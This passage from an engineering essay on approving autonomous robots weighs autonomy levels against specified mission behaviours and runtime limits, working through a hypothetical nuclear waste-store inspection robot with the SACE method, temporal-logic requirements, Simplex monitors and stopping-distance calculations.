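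The human who "can intervene" may not narrow the gap much. If the robots travel at half a metre per second, an operator who waits to see whether one stops 5 centimetres from a container has a tenth of a second to act, which is too short for a person to react. The operator does have a stop button, as the level indicates, but could not press it in time to prevent a collision.

A lower level isn't necessarily safer either. A person driving the robot by remote control, with a delayed camera picture, could hit more containers than the better of the two robots does alone. The Defense Science Board notes that people often can't react fast enough, or overcome network delays, to steer a remote vehicle safely. Moving up the scale can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how well the human and the machine each do the job.

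Defenders of J3016 can correctly reply that it is not meant to rate safety, since its levels are descriptive labels and not a ranking. The objection therefore does not show a flaw in J3016, but it does rule out using a level as evidence that a system is safe.

An autonomy level can leave out functions that matter for safety. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that SAE's scale excludes emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the driving task. This is consistent with SAE's focus on the driver's role, but a car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian and one that doesn't can both be at level 0. A regulator concerned with road deaths would want to know whether a car has emergency braking.

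People also use levels to set requirements, not just to describe systems. Kaliardos discusses an advisory committee that proposed rules for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. The committee appeared to recommend that a drone's automation level should determine both the pilot's qualifications and the equipment on board. Basing qualifications on levels makes some sense, since a person who only responds to alerts needs different training from one who flies the aircraft, although Kaliardos thinks that even this depends on details that levels don't show. The case for basing equipment on levels is much weaker. Whether a drone needs a second radio or a better obstacle sensor depends on what can fail, how often and with what consequences, and a level contains none of that information.

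## The case for specifying required mission behaviours

Supporters of behaviour requirements start from questions such as whether a drone needs a second radio. The answer depends on what the drone has to do when the first one fails.

SACE, the York guidance, is one of the most detailed public methods for answering these questions. Hawkins and colleagues first issued it in 2022 and updated it in July 2026. It has 31 activities in eight stages, and each stage adds a piece to the safety case. SACE covers only the work before deployment, and only safety, so the developer has to add the requirements that make the machine useful. The waste-store robot is simple enough to take through all eight stages.

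### From a mission to a list of hazards

The statement "inspect the store" is too vague to build or test against. A better statement is that every night the robot visits 12 points (an illustrative number), takes a photograph and a radiation reading at each, and is back on its charger by morning. Hawkins and colleagues call such a statement the concept definition, and the developer has to agree it with the system's stakeholders.

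The mission then divides into phases that each need their own behaviours: leaving the charger, driving between points, recording, and returning. While driving, the robot has to keep off the containers, and while recording, it has to hold still long enough for a steady reading. The patrol robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe has to visit four points in a strict order, stay out of known radiation hot spots, and end its patrol early if the battery runs low.

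Stage 1 of SACE fixes the operating context. It produces a definition of what the robot does by itself, a model of the places and conditions in which it works, a set of operating scenarios, and reports on checks of the model and the scenarios. The definition should include what the robot can't do. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load and unload its packages. A scenario is a sequence of events, such as a robot and a member of staff approaching the same corner from different sides. Nobody can list every scenario for a city street, as Hawkins and colleagues admit, but a closed store with a fixed layout should be much more manageable.

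In Stage 2, the team looks for hazardous scenarios. Each one combines what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. For example, the robot is following its route, a container stands in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. To find these scenarios, the team compares what is really in the room with what the robot believes is there, for each decision the robot makes. Faced with an object in its path, the robot can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. Combining these four options with whether the object is there and whether the robot believes it is there gives 16 cases to consider for this one decision.

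Some of the 16 make little sense, since a robot that doesn't detect an object has no reason to steer around it. In the worst case, the robot fails to detect an object that is there and continues at full speed. Hawkins and colleagues also flag the case in which the robot correctly detects the object and stops, because a stationary robot can block someone's way. By the end of the stage, the team has a report on the robot's decisions, a list of hazardous scenarios and a check of that list, perhaps by an independent reviewer.

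The hazard analysis behind Benjumea and colleagues' robot covers a hypothetical inspection much like this one. It identifies six hazards, including collisions, contamination, and a flat battery that strands the robot where somebody then has to fetch it. From these come 41 requirements, divided between two systems. A rule-based safety system has only four:

- stop when an obstacle is within a critical distance
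- return to the starting position when an obstacle is within a defined range
- return to the starting position when the battery is critically low
- go to the exit when radiation is too high

The autonomous system has the other 37, which cover tasks such as planning a path, knowing the robot's position and choosing the next inspection point. Keeping its list short makes the safety system much easier to verify. British nuclear practice allows this division but doesn't require it. According to *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, an independent guard, the robot's own control system or a combination of the two can perform a safety function.

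### Six requirements for the robot

Stage 3 uses the hazards to develop what Hawkins and colleagues call a safe operating concept. This concept contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", requirements for the whole machine and, where necessary, a reduced operating domain, which sets tighter limits under certain conditions, often after a fault. For example, a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might drive slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones.

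Hawkins and colleagues suggest fixed sentence patterns for the requirements. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state, "if … then" an unwanted event such as a failure, and "where" an optional feature. These patterns remove grammatical ambiguity, but the developer still needs a glossary that defines what counts as a person or an obstacle. The patterns also have no slot for how well or how reliably the machine must respond. An approver needs both, so each requirement should include a performance figure and a tolerated failure rate as well as a condition and an action.

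The performance figures depend on each other. A robot's stopping distance *d* is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time between an obstacle coming into range and the brakes acting, and *a* is its deceleration. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows at 1 metre per second squared. At half a metre per second it needs 17.5 centimetres to stop, so it can't obey a rule that tells it to stop when an obstacle is 5 centimetres away. At 0.2 metres per second it needs 4 centimetres, which leaves 1 to spare. The stopping rule is therefore useless without a speed limit. It also depends on the floor, because if dust halves the deceleration, the robot needs 6 centimetres and hits the container. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about the gap between two cars, and require developers to record and validate such assumptions about braking and friction.

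The robot's main requirements could look like those in the following table. The figures are illustrative, except for the 5 centimetres and the 5% battery margin, which come from the work on the hypothetical nuclear inspection.

| Behaviour | Condition | Required action | Tolerated failures | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the store | A patrol starts | Return a usable photograph and radiation reading from all 12 points | 1 patrol in 50 | Trial patrols in a mock store |
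| Avoid collisions | An obstacle is within 5 cm | Stop before touching it | 1 in 100,000 encounters | Proof of the stopping logic, simulation, and tests of the sensor and brakes |
| Protect people | A person enters the room | Stop within 1 second and stay still until the operator confirms that the room is empty | 1 in 10,000 entries | Staged entries in varied clothing and lighting, and deliberate faults in the detector |
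| Handle a lost link | No message from the operator's station for 10 seconds | Retrace the route and reach the charger within 15 minutes | 1 in 1,000 losses | Exhaustive check of the mode changes, and trials that cut the link at different points |
| Keep enough charge | Charge falls to what the return trip needs plus 5% | Abandon the patrol and return to the charger | 1 stranding in 2,000 patrols | Discharge tests with new and worn batteries |
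| Leave high radiation | Radiation passes the upper limit | Reach the exit within 5 minutes | 1 in 1,000 events | Simulated readings fed to the real robot |

The collision rule applies when an obstacle *is* within 5 centimetres, so a missed detection now counts as a failure.

The acceptable rates differ because the failures have different consequences. At 250 patrols a year, the site would accept five incomplete inspections annually but only one stranded robot every eight years. The first row also rules out a detector that keeps people safe by treating every shadow as a technician, because the robot would fail its inspection requirement within a week. Aviation has a systematic way of deriving such rates, described later.

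Writing the rules side by side can expose conflicts between them. Suppose a technician walks in, the robot stops, and the radio link then drops. The rule about people requires the robot to wait for the operator's confirmation, which can't arrive, while the rule about lost links requires it to return to its charger, past the technician. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the site has to decide which comes first. It might give priority to the rule about people and add a release button outside the door.

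### Inside the machine

The requirements so far describe the robot from outside. Stage 4 passes them down to the robot's parts and produces a set of requirements for each layer of the design, with a report justifying them.

In the hypothetical nuclear inspection, for example, the broad battery requirement is that the robot keeps enough power throughout the mission, and several narrower rules support it. The battery monitor must show 5% less charge than it estimates. A recharge signal must come on when the charge is less than the return trip requires plus another 5%. Whenever the signal is on, the robot must go next to the charging station, where it stays until its battery is full. Hawkins and colleagues want the developer to explain why the narrow rules are enough to achieve the broad one. A reviewer might ask what happens if a fallen object forces the robot into a long detour, since 5% may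 not cover it.

Stage 5 produces the design, a log of the main design decisions, a justification for them and an independent review. The team has to consider backup parts, recovery from faults and a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the system and takes over or stops it when it is about to break a limit. Backups help only if they differ from the original, because two identical cameras are likely to miss the same translucent door.

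A design can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid. In Stage 6, the team looks for such failures by going through the design's parts with a list of prompts. For a vision system, "less" might mean seeing fewer objects than there are, and "part of" might mean seeing half of one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks right. In their example, a shuttle's cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so it may drive too close to the footpath. The stage ends with a safety analysis report and a remedy for each failure, which may be a design change, a new requirement or a tighter limit on where the system operates. If the design changes, the team repeats the search.

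### Leaving the operating context

Stage 7 covers what happens when the system leaves the conditions its developer specified it for. The developer has to show that the system will recognise the boundary of those conditions, that it can cross the boundary safely in either direction, and that it has a minimum risk strategy for when it is outside. The developer must provide a written analysis of each, along with evidence that the system follows the strategy.

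Recognising the boundary can be hard. If the robot's radiation sensor averages its readings over 30 seconds, then at 0.2 metres per second the robot could travel 6 metres into a contaminated area before the average fully reflects the radiation there. The threshold for turning back therefore has to be lower than the real limit. If readings hover around the threshold, the robot might also turn round repeatedly. To prevent this, Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its context for a minimum period after each crossing.

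The right strategy isn't always obvious. In the hypothetical nuclear inspection, the safety system sends the robot to the exit when radiation gets too high. Abeywickrama and colleagues' robot halts instead, and someone may have to fetch it. Driving out avoids putting a person at risk, but could expose the robot to more radiation or spread contamination. Both robots could have the same autonomy level, so an approver would discover the difference only by reading the requirements.

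Handing control to a human is another possible strategy. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this takes time, citing drivers who needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car.

Stage 8 is verification, the part of SACE that changed most in the 2026 update. Its outputs are a strategy, a plan, a log of what the team did, and the results. In the strategy, the team has to choose testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of the system has certain properties) or a mixture. Tests can use the real machine in its real surroundings but can only sample the possible situations. A proof covers every situation in the model, but the model may not match the machine, and the property may not match what people wanted. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend combining formal methods with testing.

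### One requirement in temporal logic

Engineers have to translate a requirement into mathematics before they can prove it. Benjumea and colleagues did this with FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool developed by NASA's Ames Research Center. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains that ordinary language is too ambiguous for formal analysis and mathematical notation is unintuitive, so engineers using FRET write in a restricted form of English that the software can translate.

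A requirement in this form has slots for when it applies, what triggers it, which component is responsible, what the response must be, how soon it must come and how likely it must be. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which deals with a robot that helps people dress, lists only the component, the word "shall" and the response as compulsory, so an engineer can leave the deadline and the probability blank.

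In plain words, the requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues' version in temporal logic, which is a notation for statements about what happens over time, is:

`G (too_close → F stopped)`

The symbols have the following meanings:

- `G` means "globally", so whatever follows it must hold at every moment.
- `too_close` is a statement that is true whenever an obstacle is within the limit.
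- `→` means "if the first statement is true, then so is the second".
- `F` means "finally", so the statement after it must be true now or at some later moment.
- `stopped` is a statement that is true whenever the robot is stationary.

Under the whole formula, the robot must eventually stop whenever an obstacle is too close. The formula uses "eventually" instead of "immediately" because the team's model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of another program, can't handle explicit times. A robot that hits a container and stops an hour later therefore satisfies the formula, as does one that stops for an instant and then drives on.

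Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and leave real-time checks for later work. FRET itself can express deadlines, using an extension called metric temporal logic. A robot that moves at 0.2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.2 to brake could have the requirement:

`G (too_close → F≤0.3 stopped)`

Here `F≤0.3` means "within 0.3 seconds". A tool that checked this version would reject the robot that stops an hour late.

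The statements inside the formula need as much care as the symbols. In the version that the model checker proved, both statements are about beliefs: if the safety program believes that an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. The program adopts the second belief as soon as it has sent the stop command, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. In the code, "within 5 centimetres" means that the laser scanner's smallest reading is below 0.05 metres. The scanner measures distance from itself, so a reviewer would want to know whether anyone has allowed for the gap between the scanner and the edge of the robot.

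Other evidence has to cover what the proof leaves out. Benjumea and colleagues also modelled the software that passes driving commands to the wheels, and proved that once the safety program sends a stop request, this software passes on only zero-speed commands. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit. They don't report the number of trials, so the result supports the design but can't establish a failure rate.

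FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements at once. An engineer might use this check to catch the conflict between waiting for the operator and returning to the charger. FRET helps less with breaking broad rules into narrow ones. An engineer can file one requirement under another, but *Plenty to FRET About* notes that this is purely for organisation and creates no logical link. Someone still has to argue that meeting the narrow rules is enough to meet the broad one.

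### What formal modelling found in a mission at sea

Formal modelling can be useful even before there is a machine to verify. In *Developing a Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Turnock and colleagues (2019) used it to examine the requirements for a mission in a shipping channel. A crewless boat launches a small underwater vehicle, holds its position for a long time and recovers the vehicle, while keeping a radio link to a drone. The team was designing the software that would plan and manage the whole mission.

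The mission requirements were based on what the vehicles could already do. None of the vehicles had a way to avoid collisions, so the mission software had to prevent collisions by planning. This led to four requirements: the software must choose the vehicles, give them tasks, supply plans before the mission and be able to change those plans during it. Each vehicle also needed a preset timeout and a plan to follow if it lost contact.

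The team then modelled the mission in Event-B, a formal method in which engineers start with a simple model and add detail in steps. A model contains events, such as starting a mission, and invariants, which are conditions that must remain true whatever events occur. An event can have a guard, a condition that must hold before it can happen. Engineers try to prove that no event can break an invariant.

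The first model was little more than a mission consisting of tasks, which someone could define, start and complete. Even so, it revealed gaps in the requirements. They didn't specify whether the software could run several missions at once, so the team decided to allow only one. They also didn't specify whether every vehicle had to be present before a mission could start, so the team added a fifth requirement, that the software must have a minimum criterion for starting.

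In the next version they expressed this criterion as an invariant requiring that, once a mission has started, the assigned vehicles have the capabilities its tasks require. This raised the question of whether a vehicle may leave its task before the mission ends. If it may, the invariant can't hold throughout, and the team would have to turn it into a guard that the software checks only at the start. The model also included an event that removes a capability from a vehicle. Unless the team restricted that event, the proof would fail, and the engineers would learn from the failure that a vehicle could lose a capability it needed during a task.

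Adding plans to the model raised more questions, such as whether plans should change only when the surroundings do, and whether a vehicle should switch to a new plan at once or enter a safe state first. A crew would decide this on the spot, but engineers must specify the answers for software in advance. Dghaym and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that correcting an error during testing costs ten times as much as correcting it during construction, and more than 25 times as much after release. If that is even roughly right, finding these gaps in a model is much cheaper than finding them later.

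Their invariant also shows why somebody has to read the mathematics closely. As written, it pools the capabilities of all the assigned vehicles. It would hold even if the boat were assigned to dive and the underwater vehicle to tow, as long as the group as a whole could do both. A stricter invariant would match each task to a vehicle that can perform it. The proof tool would have flagged a conflict between two invariants, but it can't check whether an invariant expresses what the engineers meant.

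This was early work. The model didn't yet include time, and the paper reports no sea trials. Its main result is a list of good questions that people who knew the vehicles and the mission still had to answer.

### Why approve behaviour?

The strongest argument for behaviour requirements is that an approver can test a behaviour, trace it to a hazard and judge it the same way, whatever technology produces it.

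If an autonomous system must return within 15 minutes of losing its communications link, a tester can cut the link and time the return. No comparable test exists for an autonomy level described as "operates alone, human can intervene".

Tracing works in both directions. A reviewer can start from a hazard, such as a robot stranded in a contaminated aisle, and follow the requirements down to the battery monitor to see whether anything is missing. An engineer who wants to change the battery monitor's 5% margin can trace it back to the hazard it guards against.

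The rule about people illustrates the third advantage. A developer could meet the rule with a camera and a trained model that recognises human figures, or with a switch on the door. The switch is cheaper and probably more reliable, but it would miss someone who was already inside when the patrol began. An approver can compare the two by how often each would let the robot keep moving near a person. Hawkins and colleagues write their requirements for the whole machine for a similar reason. For example, a car must keep a safe distance from the one in front, and that becomes a requirement for its brakes only later in the design.

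Behaviour requirements can also apply to people. If the robot waits for an operator to confirm that the room is empty, the specification needs to require the operator to check the room and answer within a certain time. This gives supporters of autonomy levels much of what they want, because the human's duties are listed with the machine's.

The approver still has to examine the machine's internals, as Stages 5 and 6 of SACE require, because tests of the listed behaviours won't reveal every unlisted one. Some behaviours, such as spotting corrosion, are hard to specify completely. This difficulty is the main reason for limiting what learned components can do.

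### The list has to be right

The 41 requirements for the hypothetical nuclear inspection came from a careful hazard analysis, but none covers a lost radio link or requires the robot to treat a person differently from any other obstacle. There may be good reasons for this, as the site might lock the room during patrols. But a robot could pass tests of all 41 without anyone learning what it does when a technician walks in.

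*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to assumptions behind certification in general. Certifiers usually assume that the hazards a system will face are finite, can be identified in advance, and will stay the same for the system's whole life. Those assumptions may fail for complex autonomous systems, and the safety analysis may break down completely if someone uses a system in a way its designer didn't anticipate. The paper proposes giving the system a model of its own parts and another of its safety limits, so that it can detect when it is leaving the conditions of its certificate. For example, a sensor that reports 10 times a second instead of the expected 20 has probably failed. The models help with known limits, but the system can't detect a hazard that is missing from both.

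A new mission means revisiting the list of required behaviours. Suppose the site later wants the robot to take swabs from the containers with a small arm. The collision rule forbids this because it keeps the robot 5 centimetres away from them. The team has to rewrite the rule, perhaps to allow slow contact by the arm but not by the body, then repeat the proof and the tests. They also have to decide what the robot does if the link drops while the arm is extended, and whether the swab can spread contamination. The rule about charge still applies, but its figures may have to change because the arm uses power. Good tracing shows the team which requirements to revisit, but they still have to do this work.

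Specifying required behaviours takes a lot of work, even for small robots. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an inspection rover that searches a grid for hot spots, and the rover's hazard analysis led to 28 requirements. By comparison, assigning an autonomy level takes an afternoon. For a low-risk machine that changes jobs every week, a full specification might not prevent enough harm to justify the work.

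The method also doesn't settle how safe a system must be. Hawkins and colleagues assume that definition will come from elsewhere, and their example suggests it is hard to get. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Without an agreed answer, engineers can fill in the failure-rate column but can't show that the numbers are right.

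There is also little evidence yet about how SACE performs in practice. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reviews the experience of applying it to a robotic glovebox, a sealed unit in which a robot helps to process nuclear material. The use is realistic and demanding, but Hawkins and Osborne, who helped write SACE, were on the team. A more independent test would be to give the same robot to two teams and compare the hazards they found. If the lists differed much, an approver would have good reason to ask what hazards both teams had missed.

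## The case for limiting a system whose behaviour cannot be fully specified

Most of the robot's requirements have a clear test, such as whether it touched the container or whether it reached its charger within 15 minutes. Spotting corrosion has no such test, although it may be the job for which the site's operators most want a learned component. People who favour limits expect this problem to recur, because the tasks where learning is most useful tend to be those whose required behaviour cannot be fully specified.

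### Where the specification runs out

Engineers use machine learning mainly for tasks they can't specify completely, as Adelard points out, so a learned component's specification is usually incomplete.

If two experienced inspectors disagree about whether a stain is corrosion, nobody can say whether the model failed when it ignored the stain. This weakens hazard analysis, which usually starts by listing how each part can fail. An engineer can list the kinds of mistake the model might make, such as missed patches of corrosion and false alarms, but not the photographs that will cause them. Adelard finds it more practical to treat these failures as random, even though a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same photograph.

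The gap widens when a component plans its own actions. Suppose the site drops the fixed route and tells the robot to find as much corrosion as it can on one battery charge. A human inspector would know not to nudge a container aside to see behind it, but the goal doesn't include that restriction. Adelard expects developers to catch many such omissions early, but thinks rarer ones will probably remain after testing.

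A good plan can also look like a fault. The robot might turn away from a suspect container because the light is better from across the aisle, and an operator who didn't expect this might stop the robot. Without a definition of the right plan, a monitor can't reject wrong ones in advance. Adelard concludes that the monitor could only react when the system's state becomes unsafe.

### Justifying the wider system

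Adelard doesn't currently expect developers to show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software, so it wants them to justify the whole system around it. A developer might show that the system can tolerate any output from the component, or that something else will prevent harm. A developer who can't show either has to argue that the component removes more risk than it adds, for example by keeping inspectors away from radiation.

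A system can tolerate any output from a learned model only if it has bounds that don't depend on learning. If a model chooses the robot's speed, a few lines of ordinary code can cap it. A mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far, whatever the model outputs. Enclosing the robot works similarly if nothing inside the enclosure can be harmed. The waste store doesn't meet that condition because the containers are in the room with the robot, but a rail along each aisle might keep them apart.

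Such bounds show only that the component is harmless. Adelard notes that a random number generator could pass the same test, so the developer still needs evidence that the AI does the job better than a simpler alternative.

Ordinary software can sometimes check an answer that it couldn't have found. For example, a learned planner could propose a route, and a conventional program could measure the clearance along the whole route on a map before the robot moves. The planner might fail nine times out of ten and still be useful, as long as the program reliably rejects the bad routes. This works for a stored map and a fixed plan, but less well for decisions the robot makes while moving.

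For those, Adelard recommends runtime monitors, and it distinguishes them by what they watch:

- An environment monitor checks that conditions are still those for which the component was built. It can be hard for software to judge whether a photograph was taken in suitable light, so the site might install lamps and a light meter instead.
- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the component. Many models produce a confidence score, but Adelard warns against reading it as a probability, since the score usually comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt.
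- A behaviour monitor checks the component's outputs against fixed bounds. It needs to know where the robot is and how fast it is going, but not whether the stain is corrosion.

Software that detects unfamiliar inputs has a similar weakness to the confidence score, because it relies on the training data to define what is familiar. Adelard advises against depending on it heavily. Behaviour monitors are the most promising of the three for the robot, because engineers can specify them completely even when they can't do the same for the component.

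### Handing control to a simpler controller

A monitor also needs a way to respond when it detects a problem. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) sums up as "using simplicity to control complexity". By then, engineers had used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

A Simplex system has a complex controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that is, and a monitor that selects which one runs the machine. The complex controller runs it most of the time. If that controller is about to take the machine into a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover, the monitor switches to the simple controller. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between the controllers. *Certified Control* (2021) calls such a set of parts a trusted base, which is easier to check when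 it is smaller.

Adelard doubts that a conventional system could take over an AI component's job, so it expects most handovers to go to a human. Simplex avoids part of this problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not do everything the complex one can. If braking is enough, the robot's simple controller needs no information about corrosion.

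*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no safety rule, from *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A robot 1 centimetre from a container and moving towards it at full speed is in an admissible state because it hasn't touched anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the robot can't stop in time. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the robot leaves the recoverable states, with a margin for how much could change before the next check.

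Suppose a learned component steers the robot towards suspicious patches to photograph them. Ten times a second, the following happens:

1. The learned component proposes a speed and direction.
2. The monitor reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner.
3. If the distance is greater than the limit, the monitor passes the command to the wheels.
4. Otherwise, it discards the command and the simple controller brakes.

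### How tight should the limit be?

The smallest safe limit, *L*, adapts the earlier formula for stopping distance:

*L* = *vT* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

Here *v* is the robot's top speed, *a* is still its deceleration, *T* is the time between checks, and *e* is the scanner's largest error. *v* has to be the top speed because the learned component might accelerate just after a check. Ordinary software has to enforce this speed limit.

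Assume that the robot brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared on a dusty floor, that the scanner can be wrong by 2 centimetres, and that braking starts at once. For a useful photograph of a small pit in the metal, the camera has to come within 12 centimetres. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Top speed | Travel between checks | Braking distance | Scanner error | Smallest safe limit | Can it take the photograph? |
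|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | Yes, with 8 cm to spare |
| 0.2 m/s | 2 cm | 4 cm | 2 cm | 8 cm | Yes, with 4 cm to spare |
| 0.3 m/s | 3 cm | 9 cm | 2 cm | 14 cm | No |
| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 25 cm | 2 cm | 32 cm | No |

At 0.2 metres per second, any limit between 8 and 12 centimetres works. A shorter limit risks a collision. A limit of 20 centimetres would keep the containers safe, but the monitor would stop the robot before every close photograph, so the containers would not be inspected. At 0.3 metres per second no limit works, so the team would have to slow the robot down, fit a better camera or give up on detecting small pits.

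Adelard describes the same problem in terms of a safe region and an effective region. The system's normal operation has to fit inside both, and it can be difficult to tell whether it does. The robot's safe region is easy to calculate because it depends on a few physical quantities. The effective region is harder to calculate because nobody knows in advance every position from which the model will recognise corrosion.

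A single fixed limit also excludes part of the safe region. A robot that drives at 0.5 metres per second along the aisle and slows to 0.1 near a container could safely go much closer than 32 centimetres. A monitor could allow this by recalculating the limit from the robot's current speed plus the most speed it could gain before the next check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) explains that a safe region that engineers fix in advance takes little computation to check but can be too cautious for machines with complicated dynamics.

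A more flexible monitor works out where the machine could go next. The one in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates every position that a vehicle could reach, and switches controllers if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. Such a monitor makes fewer unnecessary interventions, but it needs more computing power and is harder to verify. If engineers keep refining it, it may become nearly as complicated as the component it monitors.

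### Is a limit just another requirement?

Supporters of behaviour requirements can reply that these limits are themselves behaviour requirements. The rule "Never get closer to a container than the limit" states what the robot must not do and under what conditions. An engineer can trace it to a hazard, test it and give it a tolerated failure rate. Supporters would say Adelard has shown only that the corrosion detector lacks a full specification, and that the machine around it can still have one.

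This reply is largely right, and it explains why prohibitions are so useful. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, separates critical properties, which the system must never violate, from best-effort ones, which it should satisfy as well as it can. He also describes planning as finding actions that avoid a bad state and eventually reach a target. An engineer needs to recognise only the bad state to write the prohibition, but to write the duty in full they would have to define success for every situation the robot might meet.

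Prohibitions are also easier to check than required behaviours. A camera above the aisle can record the robot touching a container, which is enough to establish that it broke the rule. No single moment can establish that the robot has failed to find all the corrosion, because it might still find the rest. A deadline fixes the timing problem, but somebody still needs to know how much corrosion there was.

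But a list of prohibitions can have gaps, like any other list of requirements, and a robot that never leaves its charger would obey every prohibition. The developer still needs to specify at least one task the robot must perform, such as inspecting the store.

The two positions therefore differ mainly on how to handle behaviour that remains unspecified, and a sensible developer would use both approaches. One is to keep trying to define good corrosion detection, perhaps by agreeing error rates on a set of labelled photographs. The other is to accept that the definition will stay incomplete and try to limit the system so that whatever the definition omits can't hurt anyone.

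### When stopping is dangerous

The robot's controller can be simple because braking makes the robot safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to perform a required task as well as avoid one action.

One working example is Auto GCAS, which takes over from a pilot to stop an aircraft hitting the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its safety controller is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The monitor has to start the manoeuvre while there is still enough height to complete it.

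A rough calculation shows how much that height varies. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second that pulls up at 40 metres per second squared follows a circle of radius *r* = *v*²/*a* = 1,000 metres. In levelling out from a dive at angle *θ*, it loses *r*(1 − cos *θ*) of height, which is about 130 metres for a 30-degree dive and 500 metres for a 60-degree one. If the aircraft first takes a second to roll upright, the totals rise to roughly 230 and 670 metres. A monitor that always intervened at 670 metres would be safe in both dives, but it would also take control from any pilot deliberately flying low.

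The approach can still work when a system cannot stop safely, provided that some other simple action is reliably safe. For an aircraft near the ground, that action is to climb. For a group of aircraft flying close together, climbing might cause a collision, and the right fallback is less obvious.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't need a verified backup controller. It checks for safety while the system is running, so both controllers can be neural networks. Systems of this kind keep the last plan that passed the check and can fall back on it at any time. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe, and in one of their case studies it prevents collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. However, the check and the model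 of how the aircraft fly must both be correct. Each saved plan must also end in something the aircraft can keep doing, such as flying away from each other.

Driverless cars are a harder case than either. Dstl's example of a car on a level crossing shows that braking may be the worst option. The car has to drive off the crossing, which requires knowing whether the road ahead is clear. On a motorway, a car may have to cross two lanes of traffic to reach the hard shoulder. If only a learned vision system can find the gaps in that traffic, the fallback depends on the kind of component it was meant to guard against. The case for limits is therefore strongest when the safe action needs little understanding of the surroundings.

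### Failures that the monitor shares or misses

Even a simple monitor may fail at the same time as the component it watches. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend monitors as a way to reduce how much a learned component must be trusted, but warn developers not to assume that the two fail independently.

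Suppose the learned component steers towards an unseen obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million encounters. But the camera and the laser scanner might both miss a sheet of clear plastic. If the monitor fails in a tenth of the cases where the component does, the robot has a collision once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. A bumper that stops the robot on contact would fail for different reasons, but it works only after the robot has touched something.

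The monitor cannot detect some other failures. The robot could keep the required clearance all night and still report a leaking container as intact. Limits on speed and distance cannot prevent this, because the harm comes from what people do, or fail to do, after reading the report. Adelard points out that operators may find missing information much harder to notice than wrong information.

The developer can tune the model to flag doubtful containers, so that it misses fewer patches but raises more false alarms, and an engineer can check whatever it flags. If there are too many false alarms, though, the engineer may stop taking them seriously. The site can also have people inspect a random sample of the containers that the model passed, but a sample large enough to catch rare mistakes may send people back into the store, which the robot was meant to avoid.

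Doubts about a safety argument can come from the difficulty of the task as well as the complexity of the model. If inspectors can't agree on what corrosion looks like, a more transparent model won't resolve their disagreement. Even when they agree, it may be impossible to predict how the model will treat an unusual stain. If a monitor controls the robot's movements, neither doubt affects the risk of a collision, though both remain.

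In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous systems that use AI, with the aim of reducing it. They also look for the gaps that developers would have to close to match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extending conventional safety assurance instead of replacing it, and combining the extensions in a single framework, which they say may go some way towards reducing the gaps. Until the gaps are closed, a developer who needs approval now has to rely on limits on the system for much of the argument.

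Limits needn't be permanent. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Managing assurance deficits* suggests relaxing them as experience shows that the risk is lower, much like the staged approach for ships. The waste-store robot might begin with a limit of 12 centimetres, or work only in the widest aisles.

A year of operation in the wide aisles shows little about the narrow ones. If the monitor records every command it rejects, along with what the robot would have done next, an engineer can see whether the learned component was steering the robot into a container or only moving it closer for a photograph. This gives the engineer a better reason for moving the limit than a year without accidents does.

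## How aviation turns required behaviour into reliability requirements

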